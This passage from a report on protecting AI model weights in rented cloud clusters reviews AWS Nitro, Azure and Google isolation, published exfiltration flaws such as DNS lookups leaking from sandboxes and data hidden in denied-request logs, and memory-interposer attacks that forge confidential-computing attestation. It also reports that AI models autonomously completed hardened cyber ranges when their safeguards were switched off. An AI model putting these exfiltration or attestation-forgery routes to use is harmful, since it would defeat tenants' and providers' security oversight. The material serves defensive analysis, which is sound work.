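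AWS has since described the review more broadly. On a slide in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) writes that it "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". This fairly describes the verdict on the seven claims, but a reader could easily take it to mean that someone tried to break in and failed. The review is also more than three years old, and Redford and Kuan limited their findings to the system as of early 2023.

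AWS also states in its service terms that its personnel have no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" customer content on Nitro servers or the encrypted disks attached to them. The contract gives the tenant something to enforce if the claim proves false. However, the terms cover only "AWS personnel", while the design paper also rules out access by any system.

The tenant would struggle to discover a breach. Under the same terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, and the logs that might show improper access belong to AWS. Even customers of Outposts, a service that puts AWS's machines in the customer's own building, must agree not to reverse engineer the equipment.

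### What AWS has proved

AWS has formally verified that some of Nitro's code has certain properties. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, while a test checks only the inputs the tester tries. AWS has proved that the code that reads control messages arriving at the Controller is free of memory errors, whatever arrives over the network. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a machine, so the proof is valuable where the control plane meets the server, but it doesn't limit what a valid command from the control plane can do.

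A much larger proof concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025 and released in June 2026. The original Nitro hypervisor both managed virtual machines and kept them apart. In the new design, the engine, a small program beneath the hypervisor, keeps them apart. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor still decides when to create or move a virtual machine, but it must call the engine for any operation that touches the machine's memory.

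This removes the hypervisor's usual ability to read everything in memory. If the engine works as intended, an intruder who took over the rest of the hypervisor still couldn't read a tenant's weights there.

AWS's proof that it does work runs to about 330,000 lines, which a computer has checked. It shows that the verified operations follow their specification and that they don't crash or misuse memory. It also covers confidentiality, using a property called noninterference. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell two states of the system, s and t, apart. Then every step the system takes must satisfy

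s ≈ t ⟹ step(s) ≈ step(t)

In a system with the noninterference property, two states that look the same to an observer before a step still look the same afterwards. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two machines whose public registers match but whose private registers differ. If a program sets the public register to 1 only when the private register holds a certain value, the public registers may no longer match, and an observer can then work out something about the private data.

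The property AWS proved has an exception that matters for a one-way boundary. In a two-page paper for a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe the property as holding "up to permitted declassification flows". This means some information may leave a virtual machine on purpose, for example because other software needs it to carry out a request. The proof shows that nothing else leaves through the verified operations, but not that the permitted flows are too small or uninformative to help a thief.

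The proof also omits some of what an AI developer would most want it to cover. It covers the main operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but Chong and colleagues had yet to extend it to managing PCI devices, which usually include GPUs and network cards. The engine runs only on servers with Graviton5, AWS's latest general-purpose processor, and the first of these are not GPU servers, so a developer training a large model on NVIDIA hardware is probably not using the engine yet.

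Like any such proof, this one rests on assumptions, two of which Saidi names in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*: that the compiler translates the source code correctly and that the hardware works as described. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, so they could check that the theorems mean what AWS says. They would still need evidence that the program on a particular server came from the code they had read.

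### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft and Google build their servers from parts broadly similar to those AWS uses, including separate management hardware and a protected startup process. On Azure, Boost handles networking, storage and management, and a security chip called Cerberus checks the firmware. Google's Titanium system also moves network and storage work onto separate hardware, and a chip called Titan checks that a server starts with approved firmware.

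Providers differ in how they handle access by their own staff. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to see the customer's data, and Google's Access Approval works in much the same way. These tools give tenants some control, but an approval step is needed only if staff have a way in, and the provider's own software enforces the tenant's decision. Microsoft also makes exceptions for certain emergencies and for legal demands. AWS makes the stronger claim that its staff have no way into Nitro servers at all.

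This comparison slightly favors AWS because the approval schemes cover a range of cloud services, including many where staff sometimes need to see data to fix a problem, while the Nitro claim covers only servers and their disks. AWS's rule for its wider range of services also has exceptions.

The host described in Microsoft's isolation guidance is larger than AWS's Nitro hypervisor. Azure's host operating system has direct access to the server's devices, while AWS left device drivers and network software out of its hypervisor. Tenants therefore have to trust more code in Microsoft's design, although Azure Boost takes over some of the host's work.

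Google has commissioned outside reviews of particular products. In 2022, NCC Group assessed Confidential Space, a service for running protected workloads. In spring 2025, the firm began a series of reviews of selected parts of Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' AI requests in the cloud. Neither is comparable to the Nitro review, and they offer little direct assurance to a tenant who rents ordinary GPU servers from Google.

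### The power to update

AWS can replace the software on a Nitro server while the tenant's work continues. The Nitro cards accept new control firmware in signed packages, and AWS can swap the entire running hypervisor for a new version with an interruption the tenant will barely notice. This usually helps security, because AWS can quickly fix a dangerous flaw across its servers without asking customers to stop their work.

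AWS's statement that no command can read customer memory describes the current software. A later version could add such a command, and the servers would accept that version if it had a valid signature. Secure boot would not block it, since it is designed to admit software that AWS has approved. The proofs apply to the code that AWS verified, so a changed engine would need a new proof, but nothing in the published design suggests that a server checks for one before accepting an update.

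Redford and Kuan found that no single operator or Nitro developer could slip unauthorised functions into the system, partly because the approval process involves other people. But a function that the company had authorised would pass through that process normally. So would a malicious release if an attacker controlled enough of the process to make it look legitimate, although that would be much harder than stealing one person's password.

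A government might try to compel a company to make such a release. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get past a locked iPhone's passcode protections. The phone would have accepted the software because Apple could sign it. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to comply. A cloud provider is in a similar technical position, but it already holds the machines and can install the update remotely.

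A tenant could reduce the risk by negotiating a freeze on updates during a training run, but known flaws would then go unrepaired until the freeze ended. It could also ask the provider to publish a fingerprint of every release before using it, and to have each server attest to the version it is running. A version made for one customer would then be easier to notice, as long as the attestation hardware reported the version correctly. AWS's standard terms offer much less protection, since they let AWS apply upgrades and patches from time to time. AWS agrees to make reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance, but does not promise notice in an emergency.

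## Security tests of cloud isolation

Outside researchers have tested some of the systems described in providers' design documents, as well as the network controls that tenants set. The provider's software enforces those network controls, so they cannot constrain the provider, but a tenant still needs them to stop everyone else, including an intruder already running code on the cluster.

### Controls a tenant can set

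On AWS, a tenant's servers sit in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network defined in software. Without an internet gateway, the servers have no direct route to the internet and nobody on the internet can connect to them. This would also cut them off from much of AWS, because programs normally reach services such as S3, AWS's file storage, at public addresses. A private endpoint restores access to one service by adding a private route to it from the network.

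Trend Micro's *Endpoint exposed* warns that if a tenant leaves an endpoint to a cloud service unrestricted, anyone inside the network can use credentials from any AWS account to reach any resource in that service. Because other customers also use S3, an intruder could log in with their own account and copy the tenant's files into their own storage.

An endpoint policy prevents this by listing the identities and resources that requests may involve. Tracebit's *No wildcard* gives an example policy that allows access to a single bucket, S3's unit of storage. A second rule, on the bucket, can refuse requests that don't come through the endpoint. With both rules in place, an intruder inside the network can't write to a different bucket, and an accomplice outside can't read the permitted one.

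Two further controls cover more than one network. An organisation policy limits what all of a tenant's accounts may do, even if their local administrators allow more. Google Cloud's service perimeter encloses a group of projects and blocks calls to covered services that cross the perimeter, even when the caller has valid credentials.

| Control | What it blocks | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
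| No internet gateway | Direct connections to and from the internet | Name lookups; calls through private endpoints |
| Private endpoint with an open policy | Nothing within that service | Requests to any customer's resources |
| Endpoint policy | Requests involving unlisted identities or resources | Permitted requests and their log entries |
| Organisation policy | Forbidden actions by the tenant's own accounts | Requests made with an outsider's credentials |
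| Service perimeter | Calls to covered services across its edge | Services the perimeter does not cover |

Several provider services remain reachable even when a tenant uses all of these controls. Servers have to look up the addresses of the services they use, and programs need credentials from the identity system. Training jobs read and write storage, and AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records the calls they make. The controls restrict who can make which requests, but none of them makes a permitted exchange one-way, because even a request to read a file sends text out.

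### Name lookups from an isolated sandbox

AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code that AI agents write. AWS advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust tested this by running a program in the sandbox that tried to connect to an internet domain. The connection failed, but the DNS lookup for the domain reached a server the researchers controlled, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026).

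A machine that needs an address sends the name to a nearby resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers until it reaches one chosen by the name's owner. AWS's resolver forwarded the sandboxed program's queries in this way, so the program could exchange data with an outside server without connecting to the internet itself. As with any lookup, the name can carry data out, and the owner's answer can carry commands back in. BeyondTrust used this to build a two-way channel and extract test files from storage that the sandbox had permission to read. The program did not escape its virtual machine, so only the network boundary failed.

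An attacker would still have to get code into the sandbox. This is easier when an AI agent writes the code, because instructions hidden in a spreadsheet may cause the agent to include something harmful. Harmful code could also come from a compromised software library, and the interpreter came with more than 270 libraries.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within days. AWS released a fix in November but withdrew it the same month. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, saying the sandbox needs lookups to find S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in mid-April. AWS knew for seven months that a mode it had sold as fully isolated was not, while a tenant who relied on the original description would have had no reason to check.

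AWS had recommended its VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested that mode on 26 April and found that DNS lookups still leaked out unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which resolves only the domain names the customer permits.

The channel can be fast if many servers use it at once. If each of 10,000 servers makes 100 lookups a second and each lookup carries 40 bytes, together they send 40 megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte of weights in about seven hours. Anyone watching would notice a million unfamiliar names a second, and the provider might limit the rate, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one lookup.

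### Data in the record of a refused request

A request can carry data out of a network even when it is denied. Tracebit's *Breaching the data perimeter* describes a flaw in how CloudTrail recorded requests that an endpoint policy had denied. When an intruder in one customer's network requested a resource in another customer's account, the denial could appear in both customers' logs. Each entry included up to a kilobyte of text chosen by the requester.

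An attacker could therefore own the resource, send it requests from the victim's network and collect the data from their own log. The data reached that log even though the endpoint policy correctly denied every request, and the victim's other policies did not have to permit the requests either. Sending a terabyte this way would take about a billion requests, but a single request could carry a key.

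Tracebit demonstrated the flaw with DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The attacker needed a foothold in the network, some credentials from the victim's account and an endpoint for DynamoDB. If the victim had not turned on detailed logging for the database, which costs extra, the attacker's log might hold the only record of the requests. S3 did not have the flaw, because AWS already withheld log entries for requests that an S3 endpoint policy had denied. Tracebit suspected that S3 was the exception, but it had historical logs to prove the flaw only for DynamoDB.

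AWS learned of the flaw in June 2024 and changed CloudTrail that September. Now, when an endpoint policy denies a request, neither the caller nor the resource owner receives an entry. On its own, this change would have hidden attempted thefts from the victim as well. AWS therefore introduced a separate log for the endpoint's owner, which customers have to turn on. AWS acknowledges that endpoint owners previously had no way to record such denials. According to Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events*, this log is the only one from AWS that shows an intruder using outside credentials to reach outside resources.

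That log had a gap too. Some S3 buckets accept anonymous requests, which carry no credentials. Researchers at the security company Varonis sent such requests through a private endpoint to a bucket in a different account, and Varonis' *The Invisible Footprint* (2026) reports that no entry appeared in any log of the sending account. An intruder could therefore have uploaded files to their own bucket without leaving a trace in that account's logs. AWS has since begun logging these requests.

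Only AWS could close the leak Tracebit describes, because an endpoint policy could not stop it. A strict endpoint policy would have blocked the uploads Varonis describes, so the missing log entries mattered most to tenants whose policies were too loose.

### A flaw in the identity system

The most serious of these flaws bypassed network controls. It affected Entra ID, the Microsoft identity system that controls who can sign in to a customer's Azure account and what they can do there. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes how a researcher, using a test account, found a way to act as any user in almost any other customer's Entra ID.

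The flaw involved a special kind of token that Microsoft's own services used to act on behalf of users when contacting one another. An old programming interface to the directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. A token from the researcher's account could therefore pass as one from another customer's, with the rights of that customer's most powerful administrator.

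No setting would have protected a tenant, because these tokens were exempt from customers' own access rules. Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued a token, and the old interface did not log what a caller read. Changes usually left a log entry, but it looked much like an entry for a change made by a real administrator.

The top administrator of an Entra ID tenant can take control of its Azure resources, and can then rewrite firewall rules, add a route to the internet or create new users. An attacker with this role could therefore have used the control plane to open a cluster's boundary without finding a gap in it. Tenants have no control over mistakes in how Microsoft's internal services trust each other.

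Microsoft received the report on 14 July 2025 and released a fix worldwide three days later. In August it stopped customers' applications from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but outsiders can't check this, and customers had few records of their own to compare.

The researcher tested each step only in accounts they had permission to test. They could not test Microsoft's separate national clouds, but an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed there because those clouds sign tokens with their own keys.

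### Memory leaks between virtual machines

Tenants who rent part of a server also depend on the hypervisor to isolate that server's virtual machines from each other. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested in *Rain* whether an ordinary customer could read another customer's memory on AWS and Google Cloud.

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and running ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. In 2018 researchers disclosed L1TF, a flaw in many Intel processors that let a virtual machine read whatever was in the cache closest to the processor core. Newer chips do not have it. On older ones, fixing it completely in software would slow the machines too much, so providers instead try to keep other customers' data out of that cache by clearing it at certain moments and not running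 two customers' virtual machines on the same core at once.

Hertogh and colleagues got around this by combining L1TF with a second weakness that seemed harmless on its own. The second weakness made the hypervisor load attacker-chosen data into the cache, where L1TF could read it. They had only the access any customer has and no inside knowledge of either cloud. To protect other customers, they rented whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines, with both companies' permission.

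On Google Cloud, the attack recovered the private key of a web server in the neighbouring virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, taking about 14 hours on average. It also succeeded in all ten runs under heavy traffic from other programs. On AWS, the attack read some of the hypervisor's own data but nothing from the other virtual machine. Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of work.

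The AWS result shows the value of having more than one defence. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that customers' virtual machines never share core caches or threads, so data cannot leak between them through those parts. The attack went through the hypervisor, so it did not need such sharing. It failed because AWS had also removed customers' memory from the part of the address space that an attacker could make the hypervisor read. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, told customers that their data on Nitro was not at risk. Hertogh and colleagues are more cautious. They confirmed that the main route was closed but did not check whether customer data could leak from elsewhere, such as the buffers that hold data on its way to a disk or network.

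Both companies patched the second weakness, and Google added a defence that keeps sensitive data out of the memory the hypervisor can normally access. Google also paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

This attack would be a poor way to steal a large model. It read about one byte per second, so a terabyte would take more than 30,000 years from one server and about three years from 10,000. Reading a 32-byte key would take about half a minute, but finding it took most of the 14 hours. The attacker also needs a virtual machine on the same physical server, and a developer who rents whole servers does not share them with other customers. The risk is greater for the smaller machines around a cluster, such as those that store its keys or manage its user accounts.

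### Patched flaws and undiscovered ones

Each of these tests proved that a path existed in a particular system on a particular date. Repeating a test after a fix can show that the same path no longer works, but not how many others remain. The history of these systems gives some reason to expect more. In 2020 Google searched its hypervisor's code for one kind of weakness and removed every case it could find, but Hertogh and colleagues found and used another five years later. The gap that Varonis reported was in a log that AWS had introduced to make endpoints easier to monitor.

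If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of the total. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose each team finds ten flaws. If five are the same, the estimate is 20 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 15. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, of which they have found 19. The formula is correct only if every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Cloud providers do not publish the complete lists of flaws that a tenant would need to make even this estimate.

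Outside researchers attack clouds from the customer's side because that is the side they can rent. None of these tests started from inside the control plane or examined the management path to a server. The absence of published flaws in those areas may reflect good engineering or a lack of testers.

### The falling cost of an attack

Finding flaws like these has usually required scarce experts and a lot of time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how quickly that is changing. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

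AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak route. Each model began on a computer with access to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the credentials of the research network's main administrator.

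AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) lists 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
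| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As well as trying known tricks, the models formed theories about how the defences worked, tested those theories, and built tools when they had none that fitted. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

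- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- No person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

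The range was also small and had no cloud services, so the result does not show that a model can break out of a cloud server or take over a provider's control plane. The models did not have to move a large file out unnoticed, either. The range most resembles the office network from which a developer's staff manage a rented cluster. An intruder who became an administrator there could change the tenant's endpoint policies without finding any flaw in the cloud.

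Evidence from real products is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Finding a flaw in a major provider's hypervisor might well be an "Elite" challenge.

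The price of an attempt is still falling. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, published by The Decoder, cites AISI figures that put one long attempt at The Last Ones range at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. An attempt costs this much whether or not it succeeds. Models with public weights trailed the best closed models by about seven months on that range, and users of public-weight models can remove any safeguards.

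Cheap attempts weaken defenders' common argument that a boundary is probably sound because nobody has broken it yet. An attacker could buy more than 400,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price for the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. A defended network would detect many of these runs, but an attacker can study copies of the software elsewhere without alerting anyone. Providers have the advantage of seeing all of their own code, and they can run the same models on it and fix the flaws they find.

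## Confidential computing and its experimental record

A tenant who cannot stop data from leaving a rented cluster could instead make the data unreadable to anyone else who handles it. Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep a machine's operator from reading a workload's memory. If it works, the provider can keep its management path, replace parts and carry the tenant's traffic without learning the model's weights.

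Confidential computing usually protects a tenant's workload by running it in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and it is supposed to stop the hypervisor from tampering with that memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that works with either.

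### From startup to encrypted output

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine. The process begins with a measured boot, in which the processor records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads into the virtual machine. The GPU starts separately, with an identity key that NVIDIA fused into the chip, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

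The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then sets up a secret key with the GPU's firmware through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. This method lets two parties derive the same secret key even if someone else reads every message between them.

In the next step, attestation, the processor signs a report containing the virtual machine's fingerprint, and the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The tenant checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. The GPU runs the tenant's programs only after attestation succeeds.

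Until this point the weights have been in storage, encrypted with a key that only the tenant holds. The tenant's key server now sends that key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. The key server has to run somewhere the provider can't reach, or the provider could take the key.

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts each block of weights again, with the key it shares with the GPU, and places it in a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the block, decrypts it and checks a tag that reveals any tampering. Both sides count their messages, so the GPU rejects an old message sent a second time.

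The GPU needs unencrypted weights to compute, so NVIDIA blocks the usual ways of inspecting it. The BMC can read little more than the card's health, and confidential mode disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters. Results return encrypted through the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine can encrypt them for the tenant before they leave the server. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

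### What a tenant can rent

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can work in protected groups of up to eight. Blackwell added encryption of traffic within the group, and the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack.

| Hardware | GPUs protected together | Traffic between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
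| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left out encryption between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. The Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among the 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat.

Google Cloud offers Hopper-generation H100 GPUs in confidential virtual machines that use Intel TDX (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Since 2024, Microsoft has offered Azure customers a confidential virtual machine with one H100 and an AMD processor.

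AWS relies on its own Nitro hardware. A tenant can build an attestable image, a package of software with a known fingerprint, and release keys only to servers that started from it. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to use such an image to keep out the tenant's own staff by removing every way to log in, making storage read-only and running a firewall inside the server. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments within a server with no permanent storage or remote login. Wilson presents enclaves as a place for highly sensitive data, such as health records, and attestable images as a way to prove what an AI workload is running.

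The main difference is that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign reports about hardware that another company operates, while AWS runs the server and also designed the hardware that produces the report. An attestable image can therefore show that the tenant's own engineers haven't changed the software, but it offers much weaker protection against AWS itself.

### The cost in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and then off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

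| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on 4 GPUs | 1.5% less output |
| Serving the same model on 8 GPUs | About 3% less output |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time per step |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same dense model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

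The GPUs calculated as fast in confidential mode as without it. The delays arose where data or commands crossed an encrypted link. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which added up when software sent many small ones. Confidential mode made a simulated step of text generation, with about 181 commands, 2.4 times slower. Recording the commands in advance and sending them together reduced the slowdown to 4%. Serving software without such changes lost 30 to 40% of its speed in some tests.

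Confidential computing slows training more than serving because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results during training, and better software can't remove the overhead of encrypting that traffic. NVIDIA reports serving speeds of up to 98% of normal on Blackwell, which is consistent with these measurements.

All of these results come from a single server, while frontier training runs use thousands. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through their network cards without involving the main processor. Confidential mode blocks this shortcut, so the data has to pass through the processor and the bounce buffers at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Large clusters commonly give each GPU a network connection of about 50 gigabytes per second, five times as fast. If a training run normally spends a fraction f of each step waiting for the network, and the waiting becomes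 five times as long, the step takes

1 + 4f

times as long as before. A run that spent 10% of its time waiting would slow down by 40%. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so this is only a rough estimate, and a real system might hide some of the delay by computing while it waits.

A newer standard, TDISP, could remove most of this problem by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but the test system did not yet have the hardware and drivers for it. Vera Rubin also helps by protecting a whole rack, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 such racks, which would still have to communicate with each other. Confidential mode is practical today for serving a model or training on one server, but its overhead for a frontier training run is still unknown.

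### Listening to encrypted memory

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the main board. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and can observe everything that passes between them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, for less than $1,000, using secondhand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier research team had put the cost of this kind of setup at about $170,000.

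The memory traffic was encrypted, but server processors use deterministic encryption. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

This was enough to recover a signing key. When a processor produces a digital signature, it uses successive pieces of the secret key to choose entries from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, then watched which entries it fetched and worked out the key piece by piece. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the relevant data onto the module they were tapping.

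On an Intel server with up-to-date protections, researchers recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. With that key, they could sign a false report for any software on any machine, even one with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On a recent AMD server, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

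For an AI developer, the false report is worse than the exposed memory. An attacker could tap one server of a trusted type somewhere else, use its key to sign a report for an unprotected machine, and wait for the tenant's key server to send that machine the key to the weights. The attacker wouldn't have to tap the server that holds the weights or defeat the GPU's protections.

The attacker would still have to get the tenant to connect to the wrong machine, which a provider could do easily because it controls the network. Attestation may not reveal the switch, because it identifies the software a machine runs, not its location. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote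 attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Its public reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues suggest that tenants verify where a machine is, or accept reports only from individual processors known to be in secure places. Either measure would make a key stolen in a hobbyist's garage useless, but it would help little against an attack in the provider's own building.

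### Making writes disappear

TEE.fail's interposer only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to keep up. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that interferes with memory at full speed. Its parts cost $159, and it takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

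The attack works because the processor can't check whether encrypted data is current. When the processor sends a write command, the interposer introduces an error, so the memory module discards the command. The interposer then blocks the module's error signal. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as new.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used the interposer to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may use. Intel's trusted firmware normally clears a new table by writing empty entries. The interposer dropped those writes, so entries the researchers had prepared stayed in place. Their virtual machine could then access any physical address on the server.

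They used this access in two ways. First, they corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine until it entered debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so ten attempts would all fail about once in a thousand. They copied the memory in readable form and then restored the original settings, which left the victim running with its attestation status unchanged. Second, they started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its fingerprint with that of a trusted one, so it passed attestation.

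Intel offers a stronger memory-protection mode that prevents the first attack but not the second. The researchers also showed that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers.

The weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time, which sits in the same package as the GPU's processor and has no socket for an interposer. But they pass through the virtual machine's memory first, and the driver in that machine is one endpoint of the encrypted channel to the GPU, so anyone who can read and change the virtual machine's memory can probably get the weights.

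### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's design relies on a secure co-processor to set up the tables that protect each virtual machine's memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that changes how the chip's internal connections route data, causing the co-processor to complete this setup incorrectly. The attacker can then read and alter a victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

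Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, found a different setting that made the co-processor work with out-of-date data. A malicious hypervisor could use this setting to switch a fully attested virtual machine into debug mode. The attack worked every time on both AMD processor models they tested. *Mior* (September 2026) redirects the co-processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, with much the same result. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, instead attacked the processor circuitry that keeps track of a program's place in memory.

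AMD treats these flaws differently from physical attacks because its design is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. AMD accepted Staleus as in scope and issued an advisory. For FABRICKED, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes from late 2025 onward and the minimum version number that includes them. A tenant can compare this minimum with the version in an attestation report and withhold its keys from older firmware. This works well against a provider that is slow to update, unless the attacker can already forge the report.

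A host can also learn about a protected program by watching which parts of memory it uses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that does this to Intel's confidential virtual machines, down to single cache lines. AMD considers such observations a known limitation and advises programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on its secrets. The multiplications in a neural network mostly touch the same addresses whatever the weights are, so a thief would probably learn more about encryption keys this way than about the weights.

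Researchers have published fewer attacks on the GPU itself, but this is weak evidence that it is more secure. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered documents because only the driver's kernel module is open source. It offers reasoned speculation about components it could not test.

### When the provider holds the building

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about remote intruders, but less sense for a tenant who wants protection from the provider. The provider already has the software access that TEE.fail and DDRop require, and it decides who may open a server.

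NVIDIA's goal is more ambitious than Intel's or AMD's. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including interposers on memory, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA cannot provide all of this protection alone, because the GPU depends on an Intel or AMD processor to protect the server's main memory, and both companies exclude memory interposers from the attacks they defend against.

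De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker might get to the hardware. A technician could install an interposer, someone could add one before delivery, or a government could compel access. A technician acting alone would also need control of the hypervisor, which a careful provider would give to other staff. Confidential computing therefore makes theft much harder for a single insider or for a remote intruder who has taken over the control plane. It offers far less protection against the provider acting as an organisation or a state that can order the provider to cooperate.

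### Leaving the host processor out

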